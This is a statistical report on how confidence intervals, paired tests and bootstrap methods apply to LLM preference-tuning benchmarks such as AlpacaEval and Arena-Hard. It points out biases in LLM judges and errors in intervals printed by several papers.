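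Preference-tuning methods also change the length of answers, so comparing them does not cancel the bias. *SimPO* reports a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 28.8% for Mistral 7B Instruct tuned with CPO and 24.9% for the version tuned with DPO, but the CPO model's answers were 80% longer. Controlling for length reverses the order, with 23.8% for CPO and 26.8% for DPO. The standard error of the raw win rate, 1.3 points for both models, does not account for the length bias.

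A preference for the answer in first position is easier to handle, but swapping the answers does not remove it entirely. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first for a quarter of the prompts, those prompts count as ties after the swap. A model that wins 70% of the remaining comparisons will then score 65%, and a larger test set would only narrow the interval around 65%.

Length control and style control correct only biases that someone has thought of and measured. Prediction-powered inference is a more general correction that uses human verdicts on a random part of the test set. Suppose the judge gives a model a win rate of 55% on all 805 prompts. On a random sample of 100 of those prompts, the model's win rate is 50% according to people and 57% according to the judge. The judge therefore overstates the win rate by an estimated 7 points, so the corrected win rate is 48%.

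The interval has to include the uncertainty in those 7 points. If $n$ of the $N$ prompts have human verdicts and $\rho$ is the correlation between human and judge scores, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

human verdicts alone. This assumes a refinement that gives the judge's scores less weight when they are less informative. Arawjo considers the judge worth using when $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. At 0.4, the 100 human verdicts in the example are worth about 154, and the half-width at a win rate near 50% is 7.9 points. The ordinary interval from the judge's 805 verdicts would be ±3.5 (own calculation). The difference between 3.5 and 7.9 is the price of no longer assuming that the judge is unbiased.

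Many papers skip this step and report that their judge agrees well with people. Arawjo's simulations suggest that high agreement offers little protection against false positives. In the simulations, ordinary significance tests on uncorrected judge ratings produced false positives most often when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90 on several standard measures, a range often described as "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so a small systematic bias shows up as a statistically significant difference. For pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced false positives but did not eliminate them.

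The correction requires the prompts with human verdicts to be a random sample, since picking the easy or interesting ones would distort the estimated bias. Arawjo's software, evalstats, does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human verdicts. The result also depends on how reliable those verdicts are. AlpacaEval's annotators often disagreed with each other, so one verdict per prompt is a noisy measure of what people in general prefer.

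### Printed intervals that can't be right

Some published intervals do not contain their own win rate. In the detailed results of Gupta and colleagues, one DPO model has an Arena-Hard win rate of 33.4% with an interval from 35.5% to 38.0%. Their main table gives the same model 35.5%, so the detailed results evidently swap the win rate and the lower bound. The correct entry would be 35.5%, with an interval from 33.4% to 38.0%. Anyone who copied the printed interval would get a width of 2.5 points instead of 4.6, which would make the DPO model look much more stable than its rivals.

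*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant of SimPO that trains only on the tokens to which the model assigns a below-average probability. The paper has a more extensive problem, because 10 of the 44 Arena-Hard intervals in its appendix don't contain the win rate they accompany. For example, it reports a win rate of 8.0% for the R-DPO version of the Mistral base model, with an interval from 8.4% to 11.1%. The *SimPO* paper reports the same interval with a win rate of 9.9%, which falls inside it.

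The entries for ConfPO itself are the most misleading. All four of its models are listed with the same interval, 15.1% to 18.0%, and the same average answer length, 699, although their win rates range from 16.9% to 32.8%. Both match the figures for the SimPO version of the Mistral base model in the 2024 paper, so they were probably left over from a copied row. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, ConfPO's listed interval is 2.9 points wide, while those of the other ten models are between 3.6 and 4.5 points wide. A reader who took narrow intervals as a sign of stability would therefore pick ConfPO as the most stable method on that model.

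Some errors in published intervals are easy to find. The win rate should lie inside its interval, two different models should rarely share both an interval and an answer length, and the width should be close to what the win rate and the number of observations imply.

### What a paper has to report

Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics at all. Among papers that do print an interval, the label "95% CI" is not enough to compare its width with another. A reader needs to know

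- the number of prompts that received a valid verdict, and the number of answers and verdicts per prompt
- the unit that the bootstrap redrew, and whether some verdicts counted more than once
- the type of interval, and the number of redraws if it came from a bootstrap
- the judge and the baseline, including their exact versions
- whether the scores are probabilities or plain wins and losses, and the share of ties
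- whether the interval applies to the raw, the length-controlled or the style-controlled win rate
- any correction with human verdicts, and how the prompts for it were chosen.

Most of this fits in a table caption. A file with the model's score on each prompt and the weight of each verdict would be better still, because readers could recompute every interval with the same unit and formula. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both produce the individual verdicts during a normal evaluation, so releasing them requires no extra experiments.

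## What overlapping intervals say about which method is better

If the 95% intervals for two win rates don't overlap, the usual conclusion that the win rates differ is sound, as long as the intervals have the right width. Two intervals can overlap even when the data clearly favour one model, so the usual practice of treating overlap as no distinguishable difference is often wrong. Either way, the result concerns two trained models, and it extends to the tuning methods only if other training runs would turn out much the same.

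### Who uses the overlap rule

Li and colleagues used this rule to compare Arena-Hard with other benchmarks. They measured separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. Among 20 models from 2023 and 2024, Arena-Hard separated 166 of the 190 pairs, the public votes on Chatbot Arena separated 163, and MT-Bench separated 43.

MT-Bench does very poorly on this measure, yet its ranking of the 20 models correlated at 0.90 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 0.93 for Arena-Hard. Li and colleagues conclude that rank correlation is a poor measure because it ignores uncertainty. One could equally conclude that the overlap rule discards information. Their third measure, the Brier score, supports the second conclusion. It uses the probability that a benchmark assigns to one model beating another and penalises confident mistakes most, so lower scores are better. MT-Bench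 scored 0.09 and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scored 0.11, although AlpacaEval 2 separated almost four times as many pairs.

Separate intervals don't guarantee that a ranking matches human preferences either. When Li and colleagues drew 250 random prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, 75.6% of model pairs had separate intervals, but the ranking had a correlation of only 0.46 with human preferences.

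A measure of agreement between two benchmarks also uses this rule. A pair of models adds 1 if both benchmarks separate it in the same order, −1 if they separate it in opposite orders, and 0 if its intervals overlap on either benchmark. The average over all pairs can't exceed either benchmark's separability. Arena-Hard's published agreement with Chatbot Arena is 90.9%, higher than Arena-Hard's separability of 87.4%, so the calculation must have left out some overlapping pairs.

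On its public leaderboard, LMArena turns overlap into a range of possible ranks, the rank spread. If model $j$ has an interval from $L_j$ to $U_j$, the two ends of model $M$'s rank spread are

$$\text{best} = 1 + \#\{j : L_j > U_M\}, \qquad \text{worst} = 1 + \#\{j \neq M : U_j > L_M\}$$

$M$'s best rank is the one it would have if its true score were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom. Its worst rank is the one it would have in the reverse case. Here is the formula applied to five invented models with 805 prompts each (own calculation).

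| Model | Win rate | 95% interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 48.5% to 55.5% | 1 to 2 |
| B | 46% | 42.6% to 49.4% | 1 to 4 |
| C | 44% | 40.6% to 47.4% | 2 to 4 |
| D | 40% | 36.6% to 43.4% | 2 to 5 |
| E | 34% | 30.7% to 37.3% | 4 to 5 |

LMArena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is stricter than the ordinary overlap rule. For example, if models A and C have separate intervals but could both rank second, they count as tied.

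The leaderboard used to show only each model's best rank, which favored models with wide intervals. Suppose a new model joined the table with a win rate of 43% and an interval from 33% to 53%. No other interval lies entirely above 53%, so the new model would share first place with A and B. New models have few votes and therefore wide intervals, and LMArena gives this as a reason it now sorts models by score and shows the whole spread of ranks next to each one.

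Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ActReview*, apply the rule more loosely. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write peer-review comments and had GPT-5.4 and human annotators compare its comments with those of other models. They bootstrap over test instances and avoid basing strong claims on small differences whose intervals overlap. They also treat any difference below two percentage points as a trend unless other evidence supports it.

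A fixed threshold of two points can't suit every sample size. The human annotators judged 200 instances, and at that size the interval's half-width near 50% can reach 6.9 points. They preferred the new model's diagnoses to GPT-5.1's at a rate of 55.1%, and without ties the interval would run from 48.2% to 62.0% (own calculation). Because the two models are compared directly, there is only one interval to check, and it contains 50%. The lead is therefore compatible with no difference, even though it is well above two points.

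### How large a gap the rule requires

Suppose that two models have independent results with the same standard error, SE. Each 95% interval extends 1.96 SE to either side, so the intervals separate only when the win rates are more than 3.92 SE apart. A test of the difference requires less. The variances of independent results add up, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ SE, and the difference is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds

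$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2}\ \mathrm{SE} \approx 2.77\ \mathrm{SE}$$

When the two standard errors are equal, any gap between 2.77 and 3.92 SE is significant even though the intervals overlap. When they are unequal, the intervals stop overlapping once the gap exceeds $1.96(\mathrm{SE}_1 + \mathrm{SE}_2)$, but the gap is significant once it exceeds $1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2}$, which is always smaller. The two thresholds differ most when the standard errors are equal and converge when one is much larger than the other.

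Nathaniel Schenker and Jane Gentleman showed in 2001 that the overlap rule finds a difference less often than a standard test does, whether or not one exists. If two independent models are equally good, their 95% intervals separate only 0.56% of the time, whereas a test at the 5% level would find a difference 5% of the time. When the true gap is large enough for a test to detect it 80% of the time, the overlap rule detects it 51% of the time (own calculation).

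The rule that intervals must not overlap is still useful as a first screen. It needs only the published table, and a reader who finds separate intervals of the right width can skip the test. Its strictness also gives some protection against false positives when a table contains many methods. But it is a mistake to treat pairs with overlapping intervals as equal, because overlap shows only that they did not pass a very strict screen.

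Another shortcut is to check whether one model's win rate lies inside the other's interval. For independent results, this errs in the opposite direction because it treats any gap above 1.96 SE as a difference. Two equally good models would appear to differ 17% of the time (own calculation).

### Paired differences

Win rates on the same benchmark are rarely independent, because all models answer the same prompts and are compared with the same stored baseline answers. A prompt that the baseline answered well is hard for every tested model to win. If a test set happens to contain many such prompts, both win rates fall and the gap between them stays mostly the same.

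Let $s_i$ and $t_i$ be the two models' scores on prompt $i$, and let $d_i = s_i - t_i$ be the paired difference. The average of the $d_i$ is the difference in win rates. The variance of a difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \mathrm{Var}(s) + \mathrm{Var}(t) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,t)$$

The covariance equals the correlation $r$ between the two models' scores times their two standard deviations. Dividing everything by the number of prompts gives

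$$\mathrm{SE}_d^2 = \mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_2$$

Models C and D in the table above have win rates of 44% and 40% on 805 prompts. Their standard errors are 1.75 and 1.73 points, and their intervals overlap between 40.6% and 43.4%. If their results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 2.46 points, and the 4-point gap would give $z = 4/2.46 \approx 1.6$, which is not significant. With a correlation of $r = 0.5$ between their results, the standard error falls to 1.74 points and $z$ rises to 2.3, with a p-value of about 0.02.

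Counting prompts shows why. Ignoring ties, the following results would produce these win rates and a correlation of 0.5.

| | D wins against the baseline | D loses |
|---|---|---|
| **C wins against the baseline** | 239 | 115 |
| **C loses** | 83 | 368 |

On 607 of the 805 prompts, both models win or both lose, so the gap comes entirely from the other 198, which split 115 to 83. If the models were equally good, this split should look like 198 tosses of a fair coin, and a result at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

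The gap needed for significance depends strongly on the correlation. The next table gives this gap in percentage points for win rates near 50% on 805 prompts, assuming equal standard errors (own calculation).

| Criterion | Gap in standard errors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 95% intervals | 3.92 | 6.9 |
| Test, independent results | 2.77 | 4.9 |
| Paired test, r = 0.3 | 2.32 | 4.1 |
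| Paired test, r = 0.5 | 1.96 | 3.5 |
| Paired test, r = 0.7 | 1.52 | 2.7 |

Setting $r = -1$ in the formula makes the standard error of the difference $\mathrm{SE}_1 + \mathrm{SE}_2$, which gives exactly the threshold of the overlap rule. The rule therefore tests for a difference assuming the worst possible correlation, with one model doing well exactly where the other does badly. So if the intervals have the right width and do not overlap, the difference is significant whatever the true correlation is.

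Arena-Hard's published intervals are roughly half as wide as they should be, which nearly offsets the excessive strictness of requiring that intervals not overlap. When the two methods' results have a correlation of $r = 0.5$, the published intervals stop overlapping at about the gap a correct paired test would require. At lower correlations, they stop overlapping at too small a gap.

Papers seldom report $r$, and 0.5 may be optimistic because sampling a single answer per prompt adds chance variation that the two models do not share. If a model's chance of winning were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, two copies of it, each sampling its own answers, would have a correlation of only 1/3. With $r = 1/3$, the comparison of C and D gives $z = 1.99$, barely above the threshold (own calculation). Sampling several answers per prompt would raise the correlation.

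The paired analysis helps most with models that behave alike. Li and colleagues say that separability matters for models of similar quality, such as checkpoints from one training run. These checkpoints probably succeed and fail on many of the same prompts, so the overlap rule misses an especially large share of their differences.

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty of a difference without a formula for $r$. It redraws prompts as before, but each prompt brings along the scores of both models:

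1. List the two models' scores on each of the $n$ prompts side by side.
2. Draw $n$ prompts at random with replacement, and take both scores every time a prompt comes up.
3. Compute both win rates on the redrawn set and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences. If zero lies outside this range, the difference is significant at roughly the 5% level.

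For models C and D with the counts above, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 7.4 points. Redrawing the prompts separately for each model would treat the paired results as independent and widen the interval to −0.8 to 8.8 (own calculation). For length-controlled win rates, step 3 has to refit the regression for both models on the same redrawn prompts.

*Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, from July 2026, bootstraps the difference between two methods directly. Its method, TCR, adds a reward to the reinforcement-learning algorithm DAPO. A language model turns each preference pair into a short checklist of points worth considering, and the tuned model receives the added reward when its written reasoning covers them. GPT-4.1 compared the answers of models trained with and without TCR on 480 prompts from three test sets. The supplement gives intervals for the share of wins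 minus the share of losses, based on 10,000 redraws of the pooled prompts. The estimates in the middle column are this report's own calculations from the published win rates.

| Model | Wins minus losses, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 1.88 to 17.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8 | 0.62 to 16.67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 7.9 | 0.21 to 16.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 | −0.63 to 15.00 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 6.3 | −1.46 to 14.61 |

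The supplement describes the improvements on the first three models as statistically reliable and notes that the intervals for the other two slightly overlap zero. This describes each row fairly, but the margins are thin. For Qwen2.5 3B, the interval's lower end of 0.21 points corresponds to one net win in 480 comparisons.

The data are compatible with TCR having the same effect on all five models, since the largest and smallest estimates differ by 3.3 points and each has a standard error of about 4 points (own calculation). They therefore don't show that TCR works on three of the models and fails on the other two. Comparing the effects on two models requires an interval for the difference between those effects, and checking which models' intervals include zero doesn't provide one.

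These intervals also describe a slightly different quantity from the paper's main table. The table gives the three test sets equal weight, so the set with 80 prompts counts as much as each of the two sets with 200. The bootstrap pools the prompts and gives each one the same weight. For all five models, the average of the three sets is 0.5 to 1.5 points higher than the pooled estimate (own calculation).

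### When one method's gain is another's loss

In some comparisons, the methods' results are negatively correlated by design. In the survey for *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, 107 people chose the best of four answers to each question, from models tuned with COALA, DPO, ORPO and supervised fine-tuning alone, so a vote for COALA could not also go to DPO.

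On the educational questions, COALA received 39.1% of the votes and DPO 28.8%. The published intervals are 29.9% to 48.3% for COALA and 20.2% to 37.4% for DPO, so they overlap widely. The appendix compares COALA's lower end with the upper ends for ORPO and supervised fine-tuning, which are both lower. It does not make this comparison for DPO, but still describes the win rates as "statistically distinct from the baselines".

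The overlap alone does not refute that claim. Suppose first that each person made one choice, as the paper's formula with $n = 107$ implies. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares, their covariance is $-p_1p_2/n$, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1 + p_2 - (p_1 - p_2)^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.679 - 0.011}{107}} \approx 7.9\ \text{points}$$

The 10.3-point lead gives $z \approx 1.3$, which is not significant. Treating the shares as independent would give 1.6, so the correlation of about −0.5 weakens the evidence here.

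But each person made more than one choice. The survey had 25 questions per dataset, and the printed results for single questions are consistent with all 107 people answering each one, which would make 2,675 choices. Treating them all as independent would give $z \approx 6.5$, but this overstates the evidence, because all 107 people saw the same four answers to a question. If DPO's answer to one question happened to be poor, it lost votes from most of them at once. Estimating how the methods would do on new questions requires resampling whole questions, and there are only 25.

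The appendix gives results for seven educational questions. COALA's lead over DPO ranges from −8.5 points, on the question about the most valuable work of art, to 55.1 points, on the one about surrealism, with a standard deviation of 21 points. Over all 25 questions, the 10.3-point lead would be significant only if the standard deviation were below 25 points. The standard deviation for the seven questions is close enough to that threshold that the lead could turn out to be significant or not in the full results (own calculation, with one missing DPO share filled in by subtraction).

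COALA's average lead is also larger in the seven examples, at 31 points, than on the other 18 questions. If the overall shares are averages over all 25 questions, its lead on those 18 must average only about 2 points to produce the overall figure.

COALA's lead is clearer on film reviews, where it received 42.7% of the votes and DPO 24.8%. The intervals narrowly avoid overlapping, and the calculation with one choice per person gives $z \approx 2.3$. The claim that COALA differs statistically from DPO is therefore better supported on this dataset, although here too it depends on how much the votes vary between questions.

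### Many comparisons and false winners

A 5% test gives a false alarm in one of every 20 comparisons of equally good models, on average, and a typical results table contains far more than one comparison. Ten methods form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, at least one pair would still differ significantly 63% of the time. At least one pair would have intervals that don't overlap about 15% of the time if the results were independent, and less often if they were positively correlated (own calculation).

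The TCR experiment makes five comparisons. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, would require 99% intervals, and all five would include zero. Together, the results are still some evidence for TCR, because all five estimates are positive and their average is 7.9 points. Even if the five models' results had a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, this average would be about 2.5 standard errors above zero (own calculation). A single interval for the average effect, from a bootstrap that keeps all five models' verdicts on each prompt together, would answer the main question better than five separate tests.

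Trying many settings has a similar effect but is harder to see in the table. The highest of several measured win rates is usually too high, because even a good setting probably came first partly by luck. Suppose a method has ten settings with the same true win rate near 44%, all measured on the same 805 prompts, and the results of any two settings have a correlation of 0.5. The highest measured rate will on average exceed the true rate by 1.9 points (own calculation). The usual interval is centred on this inflated rate and does not correct for the selection.

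AlphaPO shows how this can favour a new method over an older one. According to Gupta and colleagues, SimPO users tune its learning rate, reward scale and margin on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 and pick the final model by its win rate. AlphaPO adds a fourth setting, $\alpha$, which changes the shape of the reward and gives SimPO when $\alpha = 0$. A search over all four settings on the test benchmark includes every SimPO model plus many others, so the best AlphaPO result can't be lower than the best SimPO one, even if $\alpha$ makes no difference. With ten combinations of the SimPO settings and five values of $\alpha$, the larger search would produce an average lead of 0.9 points from luck alone, under the same assumptions as before (own calculation). Choosing the settings on separate prompts removes this advantage.

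On Arena-Hard, Gupta and colleagues report 21.7% for AlphaPO and 21.5% for SimPO with Mistral 7B Instruct, a model from before 2025. The 0.2-point gap equals one prompt in 500. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the gap would be far from significant even if the two models' scores were correlated at 0.9 (own calculation). Gupta and colleagues write that AlphaPO "comprehensively outperforms" SimPO on models including this one. They also report relative gains of 7% to 10% on AlpacaEval 2, and the case for AlphaPO depends on results like those.

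Marking the highest number in each row has the same weakness. TCR ranks first on AlpacaEval 2 for all five models and all three versions of the win rate, but for Llama 3.1 8B its length-controlled rate is 16.87% and the next-best method's is 16.85%. Changing a single verdict moves a raw win rate by six times that 0.02-point gap.

### Confidence sets for ranks

If the question is how the methods rank, the uncertainty should be given for the ranks. The economists Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm developed confidence sets for ranks and applied them to countries' test scores and to social mobility in American neighbourhoods. The same approach can be applied to win rates.

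A bootstrap can set a single threshold for comparing every pair of models. One first estimates the difference between each pair and its standard error. The bootstrap then resamples prompts, keeping all models' scores on a prompt together. For each resample, one computes how far every pair's difference has moved from its original value, in standard errors, and records only the largest movement. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces 1.96 as the threshold for every pair. The threshold is still about 1.96 for two models, but for models with similar standard errors and correlations, it rises to about 2.7 for five models and 3.2 for ten.

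A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. In at least about 95% of repetitions, all of these ranges contain their models' true ranks.

LMArena counts in the same way but decides each pair by whether the two models' intervals overlap. Applying both procedures to the five invented models, with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, gives the following ranges (own calculation).

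| Model | Win rate | Rank spread from overlap | 95% confidence set from paired differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| B | 46% | 1 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| C | 44% | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| D | 40% | 2 to 5 | 3 to 4 |
| E | 34% | 4 to 5 | 5 |

The paired analysis clearly places A first and E last, which the overlap rule could not do, even with a stricter threshold that accounts for all ten comparisons. The order of C and D remains unresolved. Their gap of 2.3 standard errors would be significant if someone had planned to compare only these two, but it falls short of the 2.7 threshold for all ten comparisons.

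The rank spread has no comparable guarantee, because each of its intervals has 95% coverage on its own. The overlap rule is strict enough to make up for this when there are few models. With ten independent models and equal standard errors, a model's rank spread misses its true rank at most about 5% of the time, since each of the nine comparisons has at most a 0.56% chance of error. With a hundred models, this upper bound rises to 55%, although the real figure should be much lower because most of the models are far apart (own calculation).

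Calculating confidence sets from paired differences requires every model's score on every prompt. A table of win rates and intervals does not contain these scores, but the public Arena-Hard score matrix described earlier has them for 72 models, enough to compare all 2,556 pairs.
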